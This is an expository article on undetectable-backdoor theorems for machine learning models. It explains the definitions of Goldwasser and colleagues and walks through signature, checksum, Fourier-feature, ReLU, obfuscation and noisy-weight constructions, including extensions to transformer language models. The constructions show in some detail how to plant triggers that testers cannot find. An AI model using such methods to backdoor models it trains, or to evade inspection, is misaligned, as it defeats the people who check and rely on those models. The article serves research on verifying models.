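# What undetectable-backdoor theorems prove, and how they are misread

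## What do the undetectable-backdoor theorems prove?

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever holds a secret change the model's output by altering the input in a particular way. Computer security researchers have been planting backdoors in neural networks since about 2017, mostly by adding doctored examples to the training data, and others have been writing programs to detect them. For several years nobody had a precise definition of an undetectable backdoor. Researchers kept publishing backdoors that got past the existing detectors, followed by new detectors that caught them, so "undetectable" meant little more than that no detector had caught the backdoor yet.

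Undetectable-backdoor theorems, which came out of cryptography, prove that someone who trains a model dishonestly can install a backdoor that no test with a reasonable running time will reveal, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definitions and proofs in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, and later papers mostly adopt or adapt those definitions.

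### A bank orders a classifier

Their running example is a bank that hires an outside company, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on applications it withheld from Snoogle. This check is hard to cheat on, because a model that does badly on typical applications will also do badly on a random sample of them.

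But a random sample contains almost no information about very rare applications, and Snoogle can exploit this. It trains an accurate classifier and builds in a mechanism that reacts only to a very rare pattern, such as a particular arrangement of the last digits of the loan amount. Then it sells a "profile-cleaning" service, telling each customer which few digits to change so that the bank approves the loan. The classifier will still pass the bank's accuracy check. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether some cleverer check would expose Snoogle, or whether Snoogle can build the classifier to pass every check the bank could feasibly run.

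### What counts as a backdoor, and what counts as a test

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor is a training procedure that draws examples from a data distribution D and outputs a classifier, h̃, and a backdoor key, bk, which is the secret information needed to use the backdoor. The party that runs Backdoor is the constructor, Snoogle in the example.

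Activate takes an ordinary input x and the key, and outputs an altered input x′. The distance between x and x′ must stay within a fixed bound γ, on some agreed measure such as the number of coordinates that differ. And the classifier must give the opposite answer on the altered input:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x),

where +1 might stand for approve and −1 for refuse. An input such as x′, or the change that produces it, is a trigger. For models that output a score between −1 and 1, a variant of the definition lets the constructor choose which end of the scale the score should land near.

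Nothing so far requires the backdoor to be hidden. A classifier that approved every application with the word "Snoogle" in the address field would count as backdoored, at least for the applications it would otherwise have refused. Concealment is defined by comparison with honest models, and stating that comparison requires some terms from cryptography.

The security parameter, n, sets how hard a construction is to break. In practice it is something like the length in bits of a key or signature, and the model's inputs need to be longer than n so that a trigger fits. A tester is a party or algorithm that tries to tell whether a model is backdoored. It is efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰.

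To measure how well a tester A does, run it on an honestly trained model h and on a backdoored model h̃, and let the output 1 stand for an alarm. Its distinguishing advantage is the gap between the two alarm rates:

| Pr(A(h̃) = 1) − Pr(A(h) = 1) |.

A tester that flags every model catches every backdoor, but its advantage is zero because it also flags every clean model. A tester that flags 3 per cent of backdoored models and 3 per cent of clean ones also has zero advantage, even though it is sometimes right. In the theorems, "undetectable" means that a flag gives no usable information about whether a model has a backdoor, not that backdoored models are never flagged.

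An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every fixed c as n grows. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, and at n = 256 it is far below 1/n¹⁰, which is 2⁻⁸⁰. But 1/n² is not negligible, even if it looks small for a given n. Cryptographers use this strict standard because polynomially many negligible quantities still add up to a negligible one, so an advantage stays negligible when an attack is repeated polynomially many times. The standard is asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as n grows, so a theorem of this kind doesn't by itself give a numerical bound for a particular model with a 256-bit key. Getting a number requires estimating how much computation the best known attack on the underlying cryptographic scheme needs.

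The results also depend on what the tester can see. With black-box access, the tester can only submit inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the tester sees the full description of the model, including every weight. Much of the security literature uses these terms for what the attacker can see, but here they always refer to the tester. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker kind of access, in which the tester, like the bank in its accuracy check, learns only average quantities such as the model's expected error on the data.

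### Indistinguishable from what?

The definition on which the theorems rest, Definition 4.6 in the full version of the paper, compares Backdoor with a named honest algorithm, Train. Both algorithms are random, since they draw random examples and usually start from random weights, so each of them produces a distribution over models. In symbols,

h ← Train(1ⁿ) and (h̃, bk) ← Backdoor(1ⁿ),

where both algorithms draw their examples from the same D, and 1ⁿ is the conventional way of handing an algorithm its security parameter. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution D, every efficient tester that receives the model without the key has only a negligible advantage in telling h̃ from h. Black-box and white-box undetectability differ only in the access that the tester gets.

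The reference distribution is the distribution of models that Train produces. Undetectability is defined as a relation between two training algorithms, so the backdoor in a given file of weights can be called undetectable only relative to a specified Train. The reference distribution is easy to overlook because people tend to speak of "an undetectable backdoor" as if undetectability were a property of the file.

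The definition alone implies that if Train produces accurate models, so must Backdoor, because measuring accuracy on a sample is an efficient test that would reveal a difference. For the same reason, triggers must be extremely rare among ordinary data.

Undetectable backdoors also limit what can be certified about robustness. An adversarial example is an input with a small change that flips the model's answer. Suppose that Train produced only models with no adversarial examples, and that an efficient procedure could certify this property without error, accepting every model that has it and rejecting all others. The procedure would accept Train's models and reject Backdoor's, in which inputs have triggers close by. It would then be a tester with an advantage of 1, which undetectability rules out. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore argue in the conference version that no such certifier can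 exist for any Train that has an undetectable backdoor. A black-box result rules out only certifiers that work by querying the model, so ruling out one that reads the weights requires a white-box undetectable backdoor.

### The order of the quantifiers

With the definition in place, the most general theorem in the paper is short. Assuming that secure digital signatures exist, then

for every Train, there exists a pair (Backdoor, Activate), such that every efficient tester with black-box access has a negligible advantage.

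The order of "for every" and "there exists" carries most of the content, and several common misreadings amount to shuffling it.

Snoogle commits to one algorithm, Backdoor, before the tester is chosen. That algorithm defeats every efficient tester, including one designed years later by someone who has its source code. The tester lacks only the key and the random choices that went into it. Earlier experimental papers had shown roughly the weaker claim that for every tester there is a backdoor that gets past it, which leaves open whether the next tester will do better.

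The theorem also asserts only that a suitable Backdoor exists, not that every method of planting backdoors is suitable. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that backdoors planted by the most popular method, poisoning (altering training examples), would probably fail their definition, because spectral defences can detect them using statistical tests for the traces that poisoned examples leave in a network.

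Finally, "for every Train" means every honest algorithm that a client might order. Whichever one the bank specifies, Snoogle has a dishonest imitation of it. The imitation inserts the backdoor, and the theorem contains no claim about the models that Train itself produces.

### A checksum with 256 groups

The same paper gives a simplified construction, without cryptography, that shows how a mechanism can be almost impossible to set off by accident but very easy to set off on purpose.

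The construction works on any neural network whose input is a list of d numbers, some positive and some negative. The constructor divides the d positions into n groups of nearly equal size and picks a secret string v of n random bits. For each group, a small added circuit checks whether the number of non-negative entries is odd or even and compares the result with the corresponding bit of v. If all n groups match, the network outputs the sign of one designated input number instead of its normal result. Otherwise, it behaves exactly as before.

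Let n be 256. For any fixed input, each group matches with probability one half over the random choice of v, so all 256 match with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. If a bank tested the classifier on a billion applications chosen without knowledge of v, the probability that any of them would set off the circuit is below 10⁻⁶⁷.

By contrast, someone who knows v can make a group match by flipping the sign of one number in it. So at most 256 flips make the circuit fire on any input, and one more change, to the designated number, sets the output. The total is at most 257 changes, and usually about half that, because around half of the groups already match.

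A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, or 588 per group. The constructor needs to change fewer than 0.2 per cent of the picture's numbers. Any number in a group will do, so if the software centres pixel values around zero, the constructor can pick one close to zero, and changing its sign will barely alter the picture.

A tester with black-box access has almost no chance of finding this backdoor, because each query that doesn't trigger it rules out at most one of the 2²⁵⁶ candidates for v. But anyone who opens the network can find the checksum circuit and read v from it, and anyone who collects enough backdoored inputs can work out v from them. Anyone who learns v can produce triggers as easily as Snoogle can.

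### The same idea with a signature

A digital signature scheme solves the second half of that problem. The holder of a secret signing key, sk, can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the public verification key, vk, can check whether a signature belongs to a message. Without sk, it is computationally infeasible to produce a valid signature for a new message, even for someone who has valid signatures on many other messages of their choice. Such schemes exist if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, which is about the weakest assumption used in cryptography.

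In Theorem 5.4 the constructor runs Train to get an honest model h, generates a pair of keys, and builds a new model h̃ around h. The new model reads each input as three parts (w, y, σ). In the bank's case w would be nearly the whole application, y a single bit, and σ a further n bits, which could sit in low-order digits that nobody looks at. For ordinary customers these digits contain whatever they happen to contain. The model then follows one rule:

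- if σ is a valid signature of the message (w, y) under vk, output the answer that y encodes (+1 for y = 0, −1 for y = 1);
- otherwise, output h(w, y, σ).

To get an application w approved, Snoogle sets y to the bit for approval, signs (w, y) with the backdoor key sk, and writes the signature into the n low-order bits. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the application.

To see why no efficient tester with black-box access can tell the models h and h̃ apart, suppose one could. The two models give the same answer on every input that lacks a valid signature, so until the tester submits an input that contains one, every reply it receives is the one h would have given. Any advantage the tester has must therefore come from runs in which it submits a valid signature, and the probability of such a run must be at least as large as the advantage.

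A forger who has this tester and knows only vk can build h̃ from h and vk, since the model contains no other secret, and use it to answer the tester's queries. The forger runs the verification procedure on each query and keeps the one that passes, which gives a valid signature made without the signing key. So if forging is infeasible, telling the two models apart is also infeasible.

The argument also proves something stronger than black-box undetectability. It would still hold if the forger gave the tester the complete description of h̃, including its weights, because vk is public. So even a tester who reads the whole network cannot efficiently find an input on which h̃ and h disagree. Such a tester may well find the verification circuit, however. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it in this construction, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden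 in Latent Space*, describe it as easily discoverable by anyone who inspects the weights. Recognising that the model has a backdoor can therefore be easy even though finding an input that triggers it is as hard as forgery.

Unlike the checksum, the signature also makes the backdoor non-replicable. Roughly, someone who sees any number of backdoored inputs, even for applications they chose, gets no better at producing new ones.

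The construction works on real classifiers. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) hid a 512-bit signature in the pixels of small photographs. Their backdoored image classifier scored 92.29 per cent without a valid signature and 0.80 per cent with one, while the clean model scored 92.26 per cent. They also found that with a longer type of signature, extracting the hidden data from a picture could take up to 25.8 times as long as the classification itself. A client who timed the model might well notice the delay. This doesn't affect the theorem, because black-box access in the formal sense covers the model's outputs but not how long they take to arrive.

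### "Impossible", and the sentence after it

Goldwasser and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can be guaranteed to catch every backdoor, because for some backdoors every such test fails. The introduction to their paper says that, under the same assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". On its own that line is too broad, and other passages of the paper contradict it. Spectral defences do detect some backdoors. Anyone who reads the weights can discover the signature construction, and for testers with that access, the paper proves undetectability only for particular training algorithms.

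The next sentence in the paper narrows the lesson to the risk a user has to assume "whenever one uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party", namely that the party planted a backdoor. Snoogle is such a party, and the bank cannot rule out a backdoor by testing the model, however many tests it runs. If the bank had trained the classifier in-house, with its own data and random numbers, the theorem would give no reason to suspect the result.

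The theorem establishes what a dishonest supplier could do, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Elsewhere in the paper, Goldwasser and colleagues write that the risk of malicious backdooring is "real and likely widespread". They may be right, but that judgement needs separate evidence about who trains models for whom and what they stand to gain.

### Four conditions

The guarantee rests on four conditions, and most arguments over what the theorems mean come down to whether one of them holds.

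The theorems assume a malicious constructor who deliberately runs the algorithm Backdoor in place of Train and obtains a key. In the signature construction, the constructor adds a verification circuit to the finished model. The departure from honest training is much subtler in the white-box constructions, where the constructor interferes only with the random numbers.

A backdoor is undetectable only to people who lack the key, so the key has to stay secret. A bank that got hold of Snoogle's signing key could sign a few applications, submit them and see the answers follow the chosen bit. The same holds for other constructions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), whose definition follows the 2022 pattern, points out that anyone who receives the key can confirm the backdoor with two queries to the model. The paper proposes this as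 a way for trainers to prove that a model is theirs.

The tester has to be computationally bounded. With unlimited time, a tester could try every possible signature on some message until one passed, exposing the signature backdoor. This is why results of this type are called computational. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a statistical result for a certain class of deep networks, meaning that no tester has more than a small advantage, however much computing power it has. But their claim that only the constructor can exploit the backdoor still assumes that everyone else is computationally bounded, since an exhaustive search would find the key.

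There must also be a stated reference distribution. This condition is easy to meet in the signature theorem, because Train can be any training procedure the client likes. It is harder to meet once the tester can read the weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) observes that a network whose weights come from a known random distribution has a natural null hypothesis, meaning a definite account of what a clean model looks like, but a pre-trained model with fixed weights does not.

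A theorem about pre-trained models therefore needs a reference distribution of clean models, and the choice can be contentious. Choudhary and colleagues offer a proof for pre-trained image classifiers in which the clean models are the original weights plus a calibrated amount of random noise. Eggen and colleagues object that the resulting distribution of weights no longer occurs naturally. If they are right, the proof shows that the backdoored model resembles a noisy version of the classifier, and a client who expected the original weights could still detect the change.

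## Which models have a proof that reading the weights reveals nothing?

The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues proves that a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone who reads all the weights, but only for two particular training algorithms, both of which produce networks with a single hidden layer. The paper's signature construction works on any model, but it is proved undetectable only to black-box testers, and the paper introduces it with the warning that "given the model, it may be possible to figure out that it is backdoored". A common summary wrongly combines these results into the claim that any model can carry a backdoor which nobody could find even by reading all of its weights.

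A contrived example shows that the combined claim is also false. Suppose the bank orders a training algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same one-line program, which refuses every applicant. The signature theorem covers this algorithm, so Snoogle can add a mechanism that approves applications with a valid signature, and a tester who can only submit applications will see only refusals. But a tester who reads the code can detect the backdoor by checking for the one-line program, because a version that approves anyone must have different code. A white-box theorem therefore has to rely on some property of honest training, usually randomness in which the constructor can hide a change.

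Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues also consider white-box undetectable backdoors unlikely to exist for arbitrary training procedures (*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, 2024). They and others have since proved white-box results for more kinds of model, and each result depends heavily on its definition of a clean model.

Goldwasser and colleagues tried to make the signature circuit less conspicuous. In an appendix, they build one from a lattice-based signature scheme as a network only four layers deep, which could sit inside a larger network with little overhead. They expect it to look more natural than an arbitrary verification program would, but they could not prove this.

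### A secret period in random weights

The stronger of their two white-box results concerns random Fourier features, a training method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer, and training never changes that layer's weights. Each hidden unit i has a vector gᵢ of d independent Gaussian numbers (random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) and a random phase bᵢ between 0 and 1. On an input x, the unit outputs

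φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

where the inner product ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Training only chooses the output weights wᵢ, and the network's label is the sign of the weighted sum of all the φᵢ(x).

Adding a half-integer, such as 6.5 or 7.5, inside the brackets reverses the cosine's sign. The constructor replaces the ordinary Gaussian distribution from which each gᵢ is drawn with one that looks Gaussian but is periodic along a secret direction. The backdoor key bk is a vector in that direction, and its inner product with every gᵢ is very close to a half-integer. To trigger the backdoor on an input x, one adds bk to x.

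Suppose ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ is 3.35 for some hidden unit in a backdoored network. The unit outputs cos(2π × 3.35), which is about −0.59. If ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is 7.5, adding the key bk to the input x raises the sum to 10.85, and the output becomes about +0.59. The same reversal happens in every hidden unit, so the weighted sum of their outputs changes sign whatever output weights training produced. In an honest network, ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ could be 7.21 for one unit and −3.04 for the next, so adding the same vector would change their outputs in unrelated ways.

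The half-integers are only approximate, so the proof requires that the original sum not be too close to zero. The constructor does everything after the random draw honestly, and can use the client's own data and any efficient method of choosing output weights, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples.

Cryptographers call the constructor's distribution "Gaussian pancakes" because the vectors lie in thin parallel slices. For an input of 10,000 numbers and a key that changes 100 of them, the construction gives the key a length of 20. Its inner products with the gᵢ then follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, while the slices are only 1 apart, so a histogram with coarse bins would look like an ordinary bell curve. The mean and variance along the secret direction are almost exactly what they would be in honest weights, so a spectral method that looks for directions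 with unusual variance would not detect it. Someone who knew the direction could see the slices immediately in a histogram with fine bins.

The proof turns a tester of networks into a tester of vectors. Someone given vectors that are either all Gaussian or all pancakes can use them as a network's first layer, train the output weights honestly and give the network to the tester. Gaussian vectors produce exactly the network that honest training would, and pancakes produce exactly the network that the constructor would. The tester can therefore distinguish the two kinds of vectors with the same advantage it has in distinguishing the two kinds of networks.

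Bruna, Regev and colleagues had already shown that telling such vectors apart is as hard as certain lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers expect these problems to be hard even for quantum computers and base encryption on them. If cryptographers are right, no efficient tester can do more than negligibly better than guessing, even with all the weights and the training data.

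Anyone who obtains an input and its triggered version can work out this backdoor's key, which is not true of the signature backdoor. The triggered version is the input plus the key, so subtracting the input leaves the key. If a customer applied for a loan, was refused and applied again with Snoogle's changes, the bank's records would contain both versions. The bank could then add the difference to other applications to flip the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training method allows a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

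### A secret direction with extra variance

The second white-box result uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Honest training again draws Gaussian vectors gᵢ and does not change them. The network averages ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩) over all hidden units and answers +1 if the average exceeds a threshold τ. In the simplest version, τ is the only number that training sets.

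The constructor draws the vectors from a Gaussian distribution with covariance I + θννᵀ instead of I. This increases their variance slightly, by an amount θ, along one secret direction ν and leaves their distribution unchanged in every direction perpendicular to it. The direction is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. To activate the backdoor, the constructor adds a multiple of it, λν, to the input. The hidden units then respond more strongly, and the average rises past the threshold.

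For example, suppose λ is 2, θ is 1, and the input has length 1 and is at right angles to ν. Adding the key raises the average from about 0.40 to about 1.20. In an honest network, the same change would raise it to about 0.89, because the units respond more strongly to a longer input even without a planted direction. The planted direction therefore accounts for only part of the rise. A weaker spike would be easier to hide, but it would narrow the gap between 1.20 and 0.89. The backdoor also works in only one direction, from −1 to +1.

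Goldwasser and colleagues only sketch the proof that the trigger works, and they say they did not try to optimise the construction. Eggen and colleagues add that a network with a single tunable threshold is severely limited in what it can learn. The result matters mainly because it shows that the method behind the Fourier construction does not depend on cosines.

Hiding the backdoor depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA (principal component analysis), the problem of distinguishing vectors with extra variance along a sparse direction (one with few nonzero entries) from vectors without it. Any finite set of Gaussian vectors shows extra variance in some directions by chance, and if the added variance is weak enough, it doesn't stand out from this chance variation. A tester with unlimited time could try every sparse direction, but there are more than 10¹³⁵ ways to choose just 50 entries out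 of 10,000.

The evidence that no shortcut exists comes from the planted clique conjecture. It concerns a random network of n people in which each pair are friends with probability one half. Someone then secretly makes k of them all friends with one another. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can tell the altered network from an untouched one when k is well below √n. Berthet and Rigollet, and later Brennan and Bresler, showed that an efficient method for sparse PCA in the relevant range would refute the conjecture.

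This guarantee is weaker than the one for Fourier features. Eggen and colleagues point out that a tester's advantage tends to zero as the dimension grows but need not be negligible. For example, an advantage of 1/log₂ d tends to zero, but it is still 0.11 in a layer of width 512.

### Why the proofs stop at frozen layers

In both constructions the first layer keeps its random starting weights, so the distribution of clean weights is known exactly. Most neural networks also start from random weights, but gradient descent then changes every layer. This training preserves the concealment. If no efficient tester can tell the constructor's starting weights from honest ones, then none can tell apart the networks that the same training procedure makes from them, because a tester given the starting weights could run the training itself and test the result.

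The backdoor may stop working once gradient descent changes the first-layer weights, because the proof does not guarantee that ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ stays near a half-integer. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, as a natural next goal, planting in the initial weights a backdoor that survives training. Later researchers have mostly avoided the problem by altering the network after training, which requires them to decide what a clean version of the altered network would look like.

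### If every honest model is obfuscated

Kalavasis and colleagues allow any training method but obfuscate the trained network afterwards. Obfuscation makes a program's code very hard to understand while keeping its behavior the same and its speed comparable. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient observer can tell their obfuscated versions apart. To apply this to a neural network, they convert it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscate the circuit and convert the result back into a network.

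The theorem assumes that honest suppliers do this with every model before delivering it. If they do, and if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

Obfuscation alone would not give white-box undetectability, as Goldwasser and colleagues had already noted. Its guarantee applies only to programs with identical behaviour, and a backdoored model behaves differently on triggers. The theorem therefore also needs one-way functions, which provide signatures and other tools for making it infeasible to find inputs on which two programs differ.

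The reference distribution here consists entirely of obfuscated networks. If every supplier delivers such networks, the bank learns nothing by reading Snoogle's. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that suppliers have good reason to obfuscate, since readable weights can reveal trade secrets or private training data. But the theorem does not cover comparisons between obfuscated and ordinary networks. If honest suppliers deliver ordinary weights, Snoogle's obfuscated model will stand out, and the bank could reject it without knowing whether it contains a backdoor.

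An obfuscated model would be unusual today. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, the 2026 paper by Choudhary and colleagues, describes indistinguishability obfuscation as still impractical, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions purely theoretical. Their extension of the attack to language models also assumes a steganographic function, a way of hiding a message in ordinary-looking text, because text has no low-order digits in which to hide a signature.

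### Pre-trained weights plus noise

Choudhary and colleagues work with a kind of network that people use in practice. They start from an honestly trained image classifier and alter only its final, fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. They make the clean reference by adding noise to those layers only. The backdoored version has the same kind of noise plus a component along a secret sparse direction in each altered layer.

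The proof covers even a tester who has a copy of the original classifier. Subtracting the original weights leaves noise whether or not the model has a backdoor, so the tester still has to solve sparse PCA. As with the ReLU network, the proof shows only that the tester's advantage vanishes as the layers grow wider. Choudhary and colleagues explain that the planted clique conjecture supports nothing stronger, and that the known algorithms for sparse PCA, although slower than polynomial time, are too fast to allow a negligible bound.

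The dispute is over whether the noisy classifier is a fair stand-in for a clean one. Choudhary and colleagues argue that whether a model has a backdoor depends on how it behaves. If the noise is small compared with the classifier's margin (the gap between its top two scores), the noisy version gives the same answers as the clean original, so it has no backdoor either. A sound detector must therefore pass the noisy version, and if it cannot distinguish the noisy version from the backdoored one, it must pass both.

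The lemma shows that the noisy version gives the same answer as the version without noise only on inputs with a sufficient margin, though the paper sometimes describes this as holding for every input. In the paper's experiments, the two versions agreed on 97.17 to 99.97 per cent of the images, depending on the network and the data. That is close enough to make the noisy version a reasonable example of a model without a backdoor.

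Eggen and colleagues object that such weights do not occur naturally. This objection still matters because a client need not use a detector that is sound in the sense of Choudhary and colleagues. A model repository could reject every file whose last layers contain unexplained noise. It would reject some harmless files, but rarely an honest trainer's work if honest trainers never add such noise. The theorem rules out telling the two noisy versions apart, but it does not settle whether noise of this size is noticeable in ordinary trained weights. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of ordinary trained weights, so neither answer has been proved.

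Eggen and colleagues also complain that the proof assumes ReLUs, while many newer networks use other activation functions. This seems less important, because the comparison of the two sets of weights doesn't use that assumption. The proof uses it to show that the trigger signal passes from layer to layer and that the noise doesn't change the classifier's answers.

### What the measurements add

Choudhary and colleagues tried the attack on three architectures (a small convolutional network, the common convolutional network ResNet-18 and a vision transformer) and three image datasets, running each of the nine combinations ten times. They then applied three existing detectors, which all try to reconstruct a trigger, to the backdoored networks and the noisy references.

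The mean distinguishing advantage was 0.12, with 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN. FeatureRE scored low largely because in most settings it flagged either every network or none.

The results vary widely around the average. UNICORN reached an advantage of 0.50 in two of the nine settings. In one of them, ResNet-18 on photographs of house numbers, it flagged nine of the ten backdoored networks and four of the ten references. But the advantage is an absolute value, so it is also positive when a detector flags more references than backdoored networks, which happened in 6 of the 27 comparisons. With ten networks on each side, a difference of one or two could easily be chance. Choudhary and colleagues present the measurements as an illustration of their theorem and don't claim to prove it this way. Tests of three detectors could not prove a theorem about all efficient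 testers.

Measuring accuracy is a much simpler test, and it would have done better in some settings. On the house numbers, the average accuracy of ResNet-18 was 94.3 per cent for the noisy references and 85.2 per cent for the backdoored networks. Across all settings, the noise lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points, but the backdoor lowered it by up to 9.1. The tester in the paper's threat model has access to the data distribution, so it could flag networks whose accuracy is well below the original's. This test would often fail as well, because the drop from the backdoor varied from run to run and was only 0.2 to 1.4 points for the vision transformers.

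An undetectable backdoor has to preserve accuracy, and several networks in the experiment lost accuracy. The proof therefore can't be read as a guarantee for the networks tested. This doesn't refute the theorem, which describes what happens as the layers grow wider and gives no number for any particular width.

### A conjecture for ordinary trained networks

Eggen and colleagues wanted their reference distribution to be ordinary trained networks, with no artificial noise added. They too add variance along a sparse direction near the output of an image classifier, but they take that direction from the network itself instead of choosing it at random. It points from one class towards another.

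The 2022 proof breaks down at two points, both of which the paper acknowledges. Trained weights follow an unknown distribution instead of a Gaussian one, and a tester can estimate the secret direction by studying the model. The second point is serious because sparse PCA is hard only when the direction is secret. Someone who knows the direction can measure the variance along it.

They conjecture that, for suitable settings, no practical test given one set of weights will reach a useful success rate, even if it knows the direction and strength of the change. The conjecture relies on training also leaving strong directions in the weights, rather than on the difficulty of a search. A tester who measures high variance therefore cannot tell whether it comes from a learned feature or a planted one.

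That is plausible for a client who has never seen an honest version of the model, and they restrict the claim to this case by assuming that the tester lacks the computing power, expertise or data to train honest models for comparison. The 2022 definition has no such restriction. The conjecture doesn't cover a tester who could train a hundred honest models and find out how much variance to expect in such a direction.

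The paper's subtitle refers to extending cryptographic undetectability to modern neural networks, but according to its limitations section, this claim is an unproven conjecture. Here too, accuracy sometimes fell noticeably, for instance from 93 to 84 per cent for ResNet-18 in one test on images of tissue samples. A client without a clean model for comparison might not know that 93 per cent was achievable.

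### Backdoors that are visible but cannot be set off

Some results that people cite as white-box undetectability are about a different property, unelicitability. A backdoor is unelicitable if nobody without the key can feasibly find an input that activates it. *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for backdoors in transformer language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, that work builds cryptographic functions directly into the weights, and no efficient adversary can find a trigger even with white-box access. But it does not achieve full white-box undetectability.

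The signature backdoor has the same combination of properties. A bank deciding whether to accept a model is much better off facing this backdoor than an undetectable one, because it can reject the model for its visible verification circuit even if it cannot demonstrate a single wrong answer.

Triggers may also be possible to find in a model whose backdoor is undetectable. Many honest networks have adversarial examples that anyone can find with modest effort, and a backdoored network that resembles one may have them too. Undetectability implies only that searching for inputs that fool the model gives no usable sign of whether it has a backdoor.

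The table lists the results, including the statistical one by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, with what each one counts as clean.

| Result | Architecture | Tester's access | Reference distribution | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues | Any model | Black-box | Output of any training algorithm the client chooses | One-way functions exist |
| Fourier features, Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer of cosines with frozen random weights | White-box | Honest runs of the same algorithm with Gaussian weights | Lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
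| ReLU network, Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer of ReLUs with frozen random weights | White-box | Honest runs of the same algorithm with Gaussian weights | Planted clique conjecture; advantage vanishing, not negligible |
| Statistical result, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa | A certain class of deep networks | White-box | Honestly trained networks of that class | None for hiding the backdoor; bounded computing power for keeping others from using it |
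| Obfuscated networks, Kalavasis and colleagues | Any neural network, after obfuscation | White-box | Honestly trained networks that have also gone through obfuscation | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Noisy pre-trained classifiers, Choudhary and colleagues | Image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | White-box | One pre-trained classifier plus Gaussian noise | Sparse PCA is hard; advantage vanishing, not negligible |
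| Trained classifiers, Eggen and colleagues | ResNet-18 and vision transformer | White-box, but without the means to train clean models | Ordinary trained networks, distribution unknown | No proof; undetectability is itself the conjecture |
| Unelicitable backdoor, Draguns and colleagues | Transformer language models | White-box | None, because the claim is that triggers cannot be found | Efficient adversaries cannot break the cryptography in the weights |

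## Would better tests or more computing power find such a backdoor?

The white-box proofs depend on problems that researchers believe to be hard, and "hard" has several meanings in computer science. A reader could dismiss the theorems by taking the word in its weakest sense, in which the hard cases may be so rare that a tester never meets one. A reader could also dismiss them by accepting that today's tests fail but expecting someone to invent a better one.

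### Hard for almost every key

NP-hardness describes a problem's worst case. For example, deciding whether a network of people can be divided into three groups, with no two friends in the same group, is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm solves this problem for every network. But it is easy for a random network of 1,000 people in which any two are friends with probability one half. Four people who are all friends make the division impossible, and such a network contains about 650 million of these foursomes on average. If detecting backdoors were hard only in the worst case, a bank could reasonably hope that its model was an easy case.

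The undetectability theorems let the constructor choose whichever algorithm hides a backdoor best, but that algorithm then draws the key at random, and the tester's advantage is averaged over the draw. An efficient test that caught every network whose key fell in an easily detected 1 per cent, and hardly ever flagged a clean network, would have an advantage of about 0.01. That is not negligible, so the theorem for Fourier features rules out such a test. It follows that any efficient test fails for almost every key, though Goldwasser and colleagues do not state the result key by key.

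The key has to be random, because a test with any particular key written into its code would immediately detect a backdoor that uses that key.

Easy keys also cannot be a small minority in the basic version of the Fourier problem, where the secret direction is equally likely to point anywhere. If a tester rotates all the weight vectors together at random, any secret direction becomes a uniformly random one, while honest Gaussian vectors stay Gaussian. So if a test worked for 1 per cent of directions, a tester with enough vectors could make it work for all of them by trying a few hundred random rotations. Unless an efficient test exists for every direction, each efficient test must therefore fail for almost all of them.

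### From the hardest lattice to a random key

For Fourier features, the belief that random keys are hard to detect rests on a worst-case assumption. A lattice is the set of all sums of whole-number multiples of some basis vectors. One lattice problem is to decide, given a length l, whether the shortest non-zero vector is shorter than l or at least α times l, where α is polynomial in the number of dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that, for either this problem or a related one about finding several short vectors, no efficient algorithm solves every instance, even on a quantum computer. This assumption could hold even if the problems were easy for most lattices.

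*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) summarises the steps that lead from there to random keys. The first step uses Learning With Errors, a problem Regev introduced in 2005. The problem has a secret vector s and many samples, each consisting of a random vector a and the inner product ⟨a, s⟩ plus a small error, all modulo some number q. The task is to tell these samples from random ones.

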